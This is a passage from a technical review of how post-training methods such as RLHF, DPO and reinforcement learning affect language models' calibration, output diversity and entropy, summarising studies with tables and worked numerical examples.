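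Most of these studies use multiple-choice questions, often from MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects with four options per question. The model's probabilities for the letters A to D are easy to read off, and because only one letter is right, each probability could in principle equal the chance that its letter is correct. All the measurements in this section concern answers, not the intermediate steps of a solution.

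### The first comparisons

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) reports one of the earliest comparisons. It mainly studied base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. When the prompt labeled the answer options with letters, the larger models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration generally improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

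Calibration depended heavily on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made it much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues also didn't expect good calibration if the prompt didn't list the options, since the model would then spread its probability over paraphrases such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

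They then ran a "quick experiment" on models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but dividing their scores by the same temperature, 2.5, largely repaired the calibration curves on three different tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with two calibration curves for a subset of MMLU, one for the base model and one for the model after post-training, which covers all training after the initial training on text. The ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074. No leading developer appears to have published such a pair of curves for a newer flagship model, and studies from 2025 and 2026 still cite GPT-4's when they introduce the problem. Most later comparisons come from outside researchers, who use open-weight models because they can download both versions.

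### What a temperature repair proves

Suppose a base model gives three options probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training multiplies all its scores by 2.5. This is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 2.5 and rescaling so that they add up to one.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Raised to the power 2.5 | 0.177 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
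| Rescaled | 0.725 | 0.202 | 0.073 |

If A is right on half of such questions, the model was calibrated before and is now overconfident by 0.225. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2.5 restores the probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The options keep their order, so accuracy doesn't change as long as the model always gives its most probable answer.

The repair that Kadavath and colleagues found therefore suggests that RLHF acted roughly like this multiplication, stretching the scale of the model's confidence but preserving the information needed to calibrate it. A single number, fitted on a few hundred questions with known answers, might then be enough to correct the probabilities.

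Restoring calibration with a single temperature doesn't prove that RLHF preserved the order of the answer options. A calibration curve averages over many questions, so a single temperature could match average confidence to average accuracy even if training had swapped the first and second options on many of them. Ruling this out would require comparing the rankings before and after RLHF on each question.

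Uniform sharpening can also change the order of confidence across questions. For example, if the options have probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01 on one question and 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18 on another, the model is slightly more confident on the first. After the probabilities are raised to the power of 2.5 and renormalized, its confidence is 0.53 on the first and 0.78 on the second, because only the first has a strong runner-up. AUROC could therefore rise or fall after training that only multiplied every score by the same constant, and the right temperature would restore it.

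Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix. Their result comes from one 2022 RLHF recipe, applied to models much smaller than today's largest.

### Llama-2 and the order of questions

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested whether the GPT-4 result holds for Llama-2-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in a base version and an RLHF-trained chat version. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. To estimate confidence, they sampled ten free-text answers to each question, had another language model judge which ones meant the same, and calculated the share that matched the most common answer.

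The chat version generally did worse on both ECE and AUC, which here means the area under a curve of accuracy at different confidence cutoffs, not AUROC. To draw the curve, one ranks the answers by confidence and plots the accuracy of the most confident tenth, then the most confident fifth, and so on. AUC rises when confidence ranks the questions better, but also when the model gets more of them right. With random confidences, for example, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% raises AUC from about 0.6 to about 0.8.

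The fall in AUC is the best evidence among these early results that preference tuning damages the ranking of questions by confidence, but it has other possible explanations. The chat model may have answered fewer questions correctly. Uniform sharpening may have reordered the questions, as in the example above. Confidence estimated from ten samples is also coarse. If two answers have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.99, all ten samples agree 74% of the time for the first and 90% for the second, so both often get a confidence of exactly 1. More sharpening produces more of these ties, even if the underlying probabilities still rank the questions well.

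Fitting a temperature improved calibration much less for the Llama-2 chat model than it had for Anthropic's. Tian and colleagues fitted the temperature on a fifth of the questions and tested it on the rest.

| Llama-2-70B chat | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.151 | 0.266 | 0.405 |
| ECE with fitted temperature | 0.124 | 0.189 | 0.361 |
| AUC | 0.865 | 0.707 | 0.407 |

Some of this may be the damage that Kadavath and colleagues warned about, but the method again explains part of the difference. When all ten samples agree, the estimated probabilities are 1 for that answer and 0 for everything else. Adjusting the temperature can't change these estimates, whereas it could lower an exact probability of 0.99. The questions also differ. The chat model had the most trouble with TruthfulQA here, whereas Anthropic's large base models were well calibrated on it when the prompt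 included lettered options.

The paper mainly proposed asking the model to state its confidence. When the Llama-2 chat model gave one guess together with a probability, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.151 to 0.071, but its AUC, which measures how well the confidence scores pick out reliable answers, also fell, from 0.865 to 0.793. SciQ showed the same pattern, while on TruthfulQA both measures improved. The model generates a stated probability as text, so it can be well calibrated even if the probabilities behind the answer are not.

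### Results that point the other way

Two studies from 2023 found that RLHF did little harm or even helped. Both used LLaMA-7B, a small base model from Meta.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) at each stage of training on predicting ordinary text, naming entities in sentences from Wikipedia, and MMLU. The first stage, instruction tuning, which trains a model with cross-entropy on examples of instructions and good responses, generally made calibration worse. Calibration worsened most with Alpaca, a set of examples that another language model had generated, and less with more varied examples written by volunteers. It also worsened with each of the three passes over the data.

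They then applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca, and ECE did not rise significantly further on any of the three tasks, even after three passes. They conclude that RLHF might not further harm a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

The setup favored this result in two ways. The starting model was already poorly calibrated, so RLHF had less calibration to damage. The RLHF stage also used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains only a small number of added ones, and LoRA had limited the loss of calibration in the study's instruction-tuning runs. The preferences came from GPT-4's rankings of other models' responses instead of from people, though it isn't obvious which way that would shift the result.

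In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) compared ordinary RLHF with a simpler method of their own. SuperHF samples several responses to a prompt and trains on the one a reward model scores highest, using cross-entropy plus a penalty for straying from the original model. They applied both methods to LLaMA-7B and to a version already fine-tuned on 12,379 instruction examples. On MMLU, they measured the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal that marks perfect calibration.

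| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| Instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

RLHF slightly improved calibration from the first starting point and slightly worsened it from the second. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy, found by taking square roots, shrank from about 0.15 to 0.13 in the first case and grew from 0.09 to 0.10 in the second.

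The rewards help explain the difference. Starting from plain LLaMA, RLHF didn't significantly raise the reward it was meant to maximize, so this run is weak evidence of what successful RLHF does. Starting from the instruction-tuned version, RLHF raised the reward much more, and calibration got slightly worse. Mukobi and colleagues suspect that SuperHF did better because it trains with cross-entropy, which fits the theory that this loss produces calibrated probabilities.

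The two studies disagree about instruction tuning, which improved calibration on MMLU in one but generally harmed it in the other, by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues saw a temporary improvement on MMLU, though, after one pass over the volunteers' examples, and they attribute it to the model getting better at following instructions. The results could differ because learning the format of a test improves calibration while overfitting to a small set of examples harms it, with the net effect depending on the data and the number of passes.

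These results show that light RLHF on a small model need not harm calibration much. They are consistent with the larger effects in GPT-4 and Llama-2-70B, which had much more extensive training.

### Supervised tuning compared with DPO

Finding out which training stage damages calibration requires versions of the same model from each stage. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the open-weight model Mistral-7B: the base model, one with only supervised instruction tuning, and one with DPO on top of that. The base and supervised versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. This matches their theory of calibration, discussed earlier, because the first two versions learned with cross-entropy and the third did not. However, the comparison covers only one family of models.

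This was part of a set of more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The questions came from TriviaQA, a harder trivia set called SimpleQA, and two sets of math problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, the researchers found no improvement in calibration with model size. Many of the tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

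Supervised tuning did little harm to calibration here but considerable harm in the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, although both used cross-entropy. The theory allows for this difference because it applies only when the questions resemble the training data and the model is close to the lowest loss on new text. A model trained for several passes over a small set of examples can keep reducing its loss on those examples while its loss on new text rises. Nakkiran and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers are often overconfident, and it would also explain why the damage in the LLaMA experiments grew with each pass.

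Even without tuning, base models became underconfident, and so poorly calibrated, when they wrote out a chain of thought before answering math problems. Suppose a model writes 50 solutions to a problem, of which 30 reach the right answer and 20 reach various wrong ones. Its confidence in the most common answer is 0.6. If this happens on every problem in the set, the most common answer is always right, so accuracy is 1 and the calibration error is 0.4. On GSM8K, the base models came close to this pattern.

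The 0.6 in this example is exactly the success rate of a single attempt, because 60% of the model's solutions reach the correct answer. It is a poor estimate of the chance that the *most common* answer is right. Whether a chain-of-thought model counts as calibrated therefore depends on which of these two probabilities one wants to predict.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested their explanation, that the model can't foresee its own final answer, on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 base models. They trained a small LoRA add-on to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was also well calibrated.

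Tuned models that used a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct. No single temperature could correct both, because GSM8K needs a sharper distribution and OpenMathInstruct a flatter one. The models had gone through different mixtures of preference tuning and other training, so we can't tell from this result how RLVR alone affects calibration. That would require controlled training runs.

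### Six recent models, with and without the chat format

Tuned models usually receive questions in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's responses, while base models receive plain text. An ordinary before-and-after comparison therefore changes both the training and the format.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separated the two by also testing the tuned models on plain text. The study used six pairs of open-weight models and read the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU. The last column of the table below is one minus the tuned model's accuracy in the chat format, which is the calibration error the model would have if it gave every leading answer a probability of 1.

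| ECE on MMLU | Base, plain text | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

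Every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base model, in both formats. On average, training added 0.131 to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 percentage points from training and 1.1 from the format, but confidence rose much more.

The Qwen and Gemma results in the chat format are close to the last column, which suggests that these models gave almost every leading answer a probability near 1. The two Llama models kept their probabilities more spread out. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE over all four options, but the published numbers seem to cover only the leading answer, because a Gemma 3 4B that was always certain would score only about 0.21 over all four.

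For models this close to certainty, ECE hardly depends on whether the answers given higher probabilities are more likely to be correct. A model might give 0.9999 to answers it is likely to get right and 0.99 to doubtful ones, in which case rescaling with a temperature could recover useful confidences. The small differences might also be noise. ECE would be nearly the same in both cases, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report neither AUROC nor a fitted temperature for these probabilities.

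The comparison also can't show which stage of training caused the miscalibration. The tuned models had gone through the developer's full post-training, and the study treats supervised tuning, preference tuning and any other stages as a single step. The comparison is good evidence that the miscalibration seen in GPT-4 persists in recent models, but weaker evidence that preference tuning in particular causes it.

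### Confidence in the model's own responses

Another way to get a probability is to show the model a question with a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and read off the probability of "true". Kadavath and colleagues call this P(True). It is closer to a value estimate than the probability of an answer letter is, because the model scores each answer separately and the probabilities for rival answers don't have to add up to one.

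With this method too, the tuned models were worse calibrated than the base models. For Gemma 3 27B, ECE rose from 0.043 to 0.240 on plain text and to 0.318 in the chat format. With P(True), however, the chat format slightly improved the calibration of three of the six tuned models.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then varied who appeared to have given the answer, placing the same answer either in the model's own earlier response or in the user's message. On MMLU, P(True) was on average 0.158 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and ECE was 0.098 higher. When they asked the model to describe its confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high", the average gap grew to 0.268.

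They call this an "ownership bias" and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was confident in it. On MMLU, however, the researchers put each of the four options, including the wrong ones, into the model's response in turn, so the model hadn't chosen these answers itself. Its confidence therefore depends on where the text appears in the conversation, even if the model would never have written it.

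The model's confidences in the individual answers were also inconsistent with each other. Exactly one of the four options is right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135–243% when they appeared as the user's. A plot of all the judgments showed no clear general separation between right and wrong answers. This suggests that the confidences ranked the answers poorly as well as being too high, although the plot pools six models, and some may have separated right from wrong answers better than others.

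The same gap appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options. It also appeared in OpenAI's proprietary GPT-5.2, where P(True) was 0.076 higher for answers framed as the model's own. No base version is available to outsiders, so this test can't show whether tuning created the bias. Kadavath and colleagues noticed in 2022 that base models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible, which makes self-evaluation harder, but their setup gave the model no marker of who had written the answer.

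Moving the answer into the user's message lowers confidence and usually improves calibration, and it requires no retraining. But the probability can shift by 16 points when the same answer changes position, so it isn't a stable estimate of whether that answer is correct.

### Repair by further training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, tried to repair the answer probabilities themselves. They attribute the miscalibration to preference collapse, which they believe carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model assigns nearly all the probability to one letter whether or not it is correct.

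Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning, starts from the finished model because outsiders often can't get the earlier versions. The simpler form trains the model with cross-entropy on questions and correct answers from the subject it will be used for, such as medicine. This greatly reduces the model's confidence in wrong answers and slightly raises its confidence in right ones.

The second form adds a term to the loss that targets calibration directly. It works in two alternating steps:

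1. Sort the training questions into groups by the model's confidence in its leading answer, and calculate the accuracy in each group.
2. Train the model so that its confidence in each group moves toward that accuracy, while it continues to learn the correct answers.

If the model is right on 70% of the questions it answers with about 0.95 confidence, the added term pulls its confidence on those questions toward 0.70. Xiao and colleagues report that their approach reduced ECE from 0.142–0.201 to 0.024–0.065 across several models and preference-tuning methods, including a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO.

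The added term can correct only the level of confidence. All questions in a group have the same measured accuracy, so the term gives the model no information about which of them it is more likely to get right. Any improvement in how the model ranks questions by confidence has to come from learning the correct answers. Unlike a temperature, which is a single number, the method changes the whole model and needs labelled questions from the subject.

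The paper also claims that such repairs have a limit. It argues that above a critical accuracy, a model enters a "non-calibratable" regime where perfect calibration is impossible, so developers must trade accuracy against calibration. This is doubtful as a mathematical claim about confidence in the leading answer, because a model that is right 80% of the time can have zero calibration error, without losing accuracy, if it gives every leading answer a probability of 0.80. The trade-off may still be real in practice if the training that raises a network's accuracy also inflates its confidence.

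## How preference tuning narrows the set of likely outputs

Calibration curves track only a model's leading answer, but the other answers lose probability when that one gains it. This matters for the value reading because probabilities can guide a choice between steps only if the second and third candidates keep a meaningful share. Researchers use the term "mode collapse" when a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers where several were likely before (a mode is a peak of a distribution).

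### The branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure spread with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each position. For a response of N tokens it is

B = exp(H / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole response, or the sum of the average entropies at each position. If every position offers four equally likely tokens, B is 4. If every token is certain, B is 1.

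Suppose a response has two tokens, and the second token's probabilities don't depend on the first.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 |
| Entropy | 1.030 | 0.375 |
| Second token | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.01 |
| Entropy | 0.325 | 0.056 |
| Average entropy | 0.677 | 0.216 |
| Branching factor | 1.97 | 1.24 |

Small differences in the branching factor compound over a long response. At 1.97 per token, ten tokens allow about 880 effective responses, and at 1.24 they allow about 9.

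Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt from base and tuned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, on tasks ranging from MMLU questions to story writing. The tuned models had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. At the start of a response, it could drop even more, from 12 to 1.2.

The second and third candidates can have very different probabilities at similar branching factors. Probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01 at a single position give a branching factor of 1.21. An even choice between two tokens at every fourth position, with certainty everywhere else, gives an average of 1.19, though the runner-up has half the probability at each of those choices. Yang and colleagues also calculate entropy over only the smallest set of tokens that holds 90% of the probability. A token with 0.90 or more therefore counts as certain, and rivals with 0.03 and 0.01 are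 excluded. A reading of 1.2 on this measure means that at some positions the rivals together still hold more than 10%.

Accuracy under looser sampling also suggests that tuning narrows the set of likely outputs. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and stopped cutting off unlikely tokens. On MMLU's science and mathematics questions, Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while its tuned version's fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The tuned model assigned so little probability to poor alternatives that sampling rarely picked them. The difference was smaller at 8B, where the base model lost 17 points and the tuned one lost 12.5.

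On the same questions at temperature 0.6, the branching factor barely differed between the 70B base model (1.31) and the tuned one (1.28). The two- to fivefold fall therefore does not hold for every task and setting.

### Narrowing as the response goes on

The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and tuned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the start of a response with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that a model's options narrow because it conditions on the text it has already generated, and that tuning lowers the branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

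The decline appeared even when the prompt was a string of random characters. A late step in a chain of reasoning can therefore have a high probability simply because it comes late, so rising probabilities along a chain don't by themselves show that success is becoming more likely.

Yang and colleagues interpret the narrowing as commitment to a path. As evidence, they report that accuracy dropped substantially when they cut off a reasoning model's responses at the 25th or 200th token and sampled new endings. This result is hard to interpret because, if a model samples both the opening and the ending with the same settings, the full response is an ordinary sample and average accuracy should stay the same. The drop must come from something else, such as different settings or a selective choice of openings.

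### Are the narrow paths already in the base model?

Yang and colleagues favour the explanation that tuning steers the model towards predictable ways of responding that it already had, rather than building new ones. They tested this with a technique called nudging. Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each response, and the much smaller tuned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability.

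The branching factor fell when the smaller model took over at the positions where the base model was most uncertain, and most of these nudges came early. A few opening words in an assistant's style seem to put the base model on a path where it is already fairly certain of what follows. This fits the steering explanation, but part of the fall may come simply from replacing the base model at its most uncertain positions. The experiment also shows only that steering can produce a low branching factor, not that tuning works that way.

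*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024), which introduced the technique, measured accuracy on GSM8K without worked examples in the prompt. The base Llama-2-70B model solved 10.0% of problems, and its tuned version solved 48.5%. The base model solved 46.2% with nudges from a tuned 7B model, which solved 25.5% alone. In one example, the base model first gave a wrong answer with no working, but after the nudge "So, let's" it reasoned step by step and got the problem right. Words that look merely stylistic can therefore change the success rate a great deal.

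### Which stage narrows the outputs

Yang and colleagues measured the effects of supervised and preference tuning separately on a story-writing task with OLMo-2, whose developer published intermediate versions. In the 7B model, supervised tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for supervised tuning. In a third set of models, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then lowered it to 2.17.

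Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 7B through two lines of training, each consisting of supervised tuning, then DPO, then RL with checkable rewards. The Think line was trained on long reasoning traces from two teacher models. The Instruct line started from the Think model after supervised tuning and was trained on answers from a wider range of sources. On each of 15 tasks, the researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt and measured how much the responses differed in meaning.

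| Change in diversity, as % of the base model's | Supervised tuning | DPO | RL | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

In both lines, supervised tuning removed more diversity than DPO did. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss to its narrow set of teachers, though the two lines also differ in other ways. Models trained with RL directly from the base model kept 93% of its diversity on average but were much less accurate than the finished models.

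Some of the lost diversity comes from models giving fewer wrong answers, as in the filtered model described earlier. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct responses only. On mathematics, 57–64% of the fall in diversity remained, so the models had also narrowed their range of correct responses. On the programming test HumanEval, less than 10% of the fall remained. The researchers removed the reasoning text before comparing responses, so these figures describe only final answers. The range of candidate steps may have changed differently.

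### Raters' preference for typical text

A reward with a KL penalty can by itself concentrate probability on what the reference model already favours, as the earlier analysis of the objective showed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a cause that lies in the preference data. They argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and call this typicality bias. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

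r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the response's real quality, π_ref(y) is its probability under the base model, which stands in for how typical it is, and α is the strength of the bias. The optimal policy then becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good responses, this works like a lower temperature. Suppose three such responses have reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Without the bias, training would not change their relative probabilities. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7 and the probabilities become 0.966, 0.032 and 0.002. Their order stays the same, but the second response loses about nine tenths of its probability and the third loses almost all of it.

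To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated both correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but the raters still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality, with an uncertainty of 0.07.

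This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, although matching on correctness doesn't rule out that some of the preference is for clearer writing. The size of the effect on training is much less certain, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, γ would then be about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the distribution would hardly sharpen.

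The paper is named after its proposed remedy, which is to ask the model for several responses with their probabilities instead of just one response. In creative writing, this made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request. The tuned model can therefore still produce the alternatives, even if it almost never does when asked for a single response. Asking for the probabilities may not help, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for a list of answers and found that the method did about as well or worse overall. For example, with GPT-4o and up to 50 answers to simple questions, one version of the plain request covered 89.8% of the possible answers, compared with 84.3% for the version with probabilities.

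### Error from the objective and error from fitting

Skobelev, Fithian and Han, in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026), dispute some researchers' view that mode collapse is inherent in language models. They measure collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match, which is the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. If people split 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 over three answers, their collision probability is 0.38. A model that splits 0.966, 0.032 and 0.002 has a collision probability of 0.93, about 2.5 times as high. A ratio of model to human collision probability above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, where the model's responses vary more than people's.

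Imperfect fitting can raise or lower the ratio. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and models trained on small samples end up at 70–30 one way or the other. The models are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50. A model that starts with its probability spread too thinly has too low a collision probability until it has been trained on enough data. Skobelev and colleagues observed both errors in small transformers trained on two artificial languages with known probabilities. For each language, they trained 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes.

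They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was already close to people's diversity, at 0.99 to 1.10. Fine-tuning on small amounts of data moved it away from that level, with a ratio as high as 2.22 on one survey. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model's ratio was within 10% of 1 on every survey.

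For computer programs, where exact matches are rare, the researchers compared the structure of generated programs with that of human solutions. The two Qwen models started out too diverse and the two Gemma models not diverse enough, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, where 1 matches human diversity. Training on human solutions moved all four ratios toward 1.

All of this training used cross-entropy, so it shows that more examples can undo narrowness in a finished model, but not how preference tuning produces it. For preference tuning, Skobelev and colleagues divide the error in two:

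E[C(π̂)] − C(p) = (E[C(π̂)] − C(π*)) + (C(π*) − C(p))

C is the collision probability, p is the human distribution, π* is the objective's optimum and π̂ is the trained policy. The first bracket is the error from imperfect fitting and the second is the error from the objective. Under cross-entropy, the optimum is the human distribution, so the second bracket is zero and enough data can remove the total error. Under a reward with a KL penalty, the second bracket can stay nonzero no matter how much data there is.

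In the example with three answers, if the biased optimum is 0.93, the objective contributes an error of 0.55. If training stops at 0.80, the fitting error is −0.13, and poor optimization has kept the model more diverse than it would be at the optimum. Skobelev and colleagues offer the formula as an accounting identity and didn't measure either part in a preference-tuned model, so it remains unknown how much of the narrowing in real models comes from the objective.

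### Does the base model's first choice stay first?

If tuning only sharpened the base model's probabilities, the base model's most probable token would remain the most probable after tuning. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tested this on 1,000 prompts in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had the tuned Llama-2-7B respond to each prompt, always choosing its most probable token, and then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token given the same preceding text. The base model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The exceptions were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of the response.

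Fei and colleagues later repeated the comparison with Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B. Whether the base and tuned models chose the same token depended strongly on the probability of the base model's leading token. For Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, the two models disagreed over 90% of the time when that probability was below 0.1. It was below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model's choice ranked below the base model's top three.

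A recent result suggests that reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable problems changes the order of candidates less than supervised tuning does. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), the base model's first choice stayed first in 78.9% of positions after supervised tuning and 95.1% after RL with GRPO. RL's changes are concentrated at some positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that where RL had substantially changed the distribution, only about 30% of the trained model's first choices had been the base model's first choice, although over 80% had been in its top three.

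The base and tuned models can agree on most tokens and still often rank candidates differently where there is a real choice. Many tokens merely complete a word or a fixed phrase, and any competent model agrees on them. The base model is also given the tuned model's preceding text at every position, so it doesn't have to produce that text itself. If agreement were independent across positions, a rate of 77.7% would give the base model less than a 1% chance of reproducing a 20-token sentence exactly. Disagreements cluster, so the real chance is probably higher, but agreement on tokens is clearly a much weaker result than agreement on whole steps. These comparisons also show only where the tuned model's first choice falls in the base model's ranking, not whether the second and third candidates kept their order.

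None of them measures whether the preferred token leads to a right answer. Changing the first choice can improve the answer, as when nudges made Llama-2-70B work through GSM8K problems, or make it worse. Fei and colleagues also tested a puzzle in which several people in turn either flip a coin or leave it alone, and the model must work out which side ends up on top. Large tuned models tended to answer that the chance of tails was 50%. The tuned Gemma-2-27B solved 11.3% of these puzzles, while its base model with nudges from a 2B tuned model solved 42.7%.

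## Entropy in the records of reasoning RL runs

Most studies of preference tuning compare a base model with a finished one, but developers of RLVR methods usually log the policy's entropy throughout training. In many runs, entropy falls close to zero early on and stays there, which researchers call entropy collapse. The arithmetic of a single update explains much of this fall, and also why equally good steps can end up with very different probabilities.

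### How one update moves the probabilities

Let π(a) be the probability of action a and z(a) its logit, the score that goes into the softmax. If r(a) is the average reward for action a, the policy's expected reward is J = Σ π(a) r(a). A plain policy-gradient step changes every logit in proportion to its effect on J. Raising z(a) by a tiny amount ε adds ε · π(a)(1 − π(a)) to the probability of a and takes ε · π(a)π(b) from each other action b. The effect on J, per unit of ε, is

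π(a) r(a) − π(a) Σ π(b) r(b) = π(a) (r(a) − J)

where the sum includes a itself. The difference r(a) − J is the advantage A(a), so with a learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, the logit changes by

Δz(a) = η · π(a) · A(a)

This result appears in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that each logit can move independently, which is a simplification because all the logits in a real network depend on the same parameters.

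Suppose a model has three possible actions, and the first two always lead to a correct answer.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Logit change, divided by η | 0.125 | 0.0625 | −0.1875 |
| Probability after one step with η = 1 | 0.545 | 0.256 | 0.199 |
| Probability after many small steps | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

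Actions 1 and 2 are equally good, but the logit of action 1 rises twice as much. When training uses samples, this happens because the model tries action 1 twice as often and so reinforces it twice as often. The odds between the two correct actions grow from 2 to 1 to about 6 to 1 by the time the wrong action's probability has fallen to 1%. By then, action 2 is less probable than it was before training, even though it is always correct.

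Both the optimum under a weak KL penalty and the natural policy gradient would have kept the odds at 2 to 1. The natural policy gradient is a variant that changes each logit by η · A(a), without the factor π(a). The widening gap therefore comes from the plain update rule, not from any difference in reward.

The rule can temporarily favor a worse step. If three steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and success rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 0, their logits change by 0.056, 0.017 and −0.073 times the learning rate. The first step becomes more likely relative to the second, although the second succeeds more often.

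### Why entropy falls

A small change in the logits changes each probability by π(a) times the difference between Δz(a) and the average Δz, where the average weights each action by its probability. Putting these changes into H = −Σ π ln π gives

ΔH ≈ −Σ π(a) ln π(a) (Δz(a) − average Δz) = −Cov(ln π, Δz)

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so entropy falls when the logits of already likely actions rise relative to the rest. For the plain policy gradient, the change in entropy is −η · Cov(ln π, π · A). *CE-GPPO* (2025) gives the same derivation step by step.

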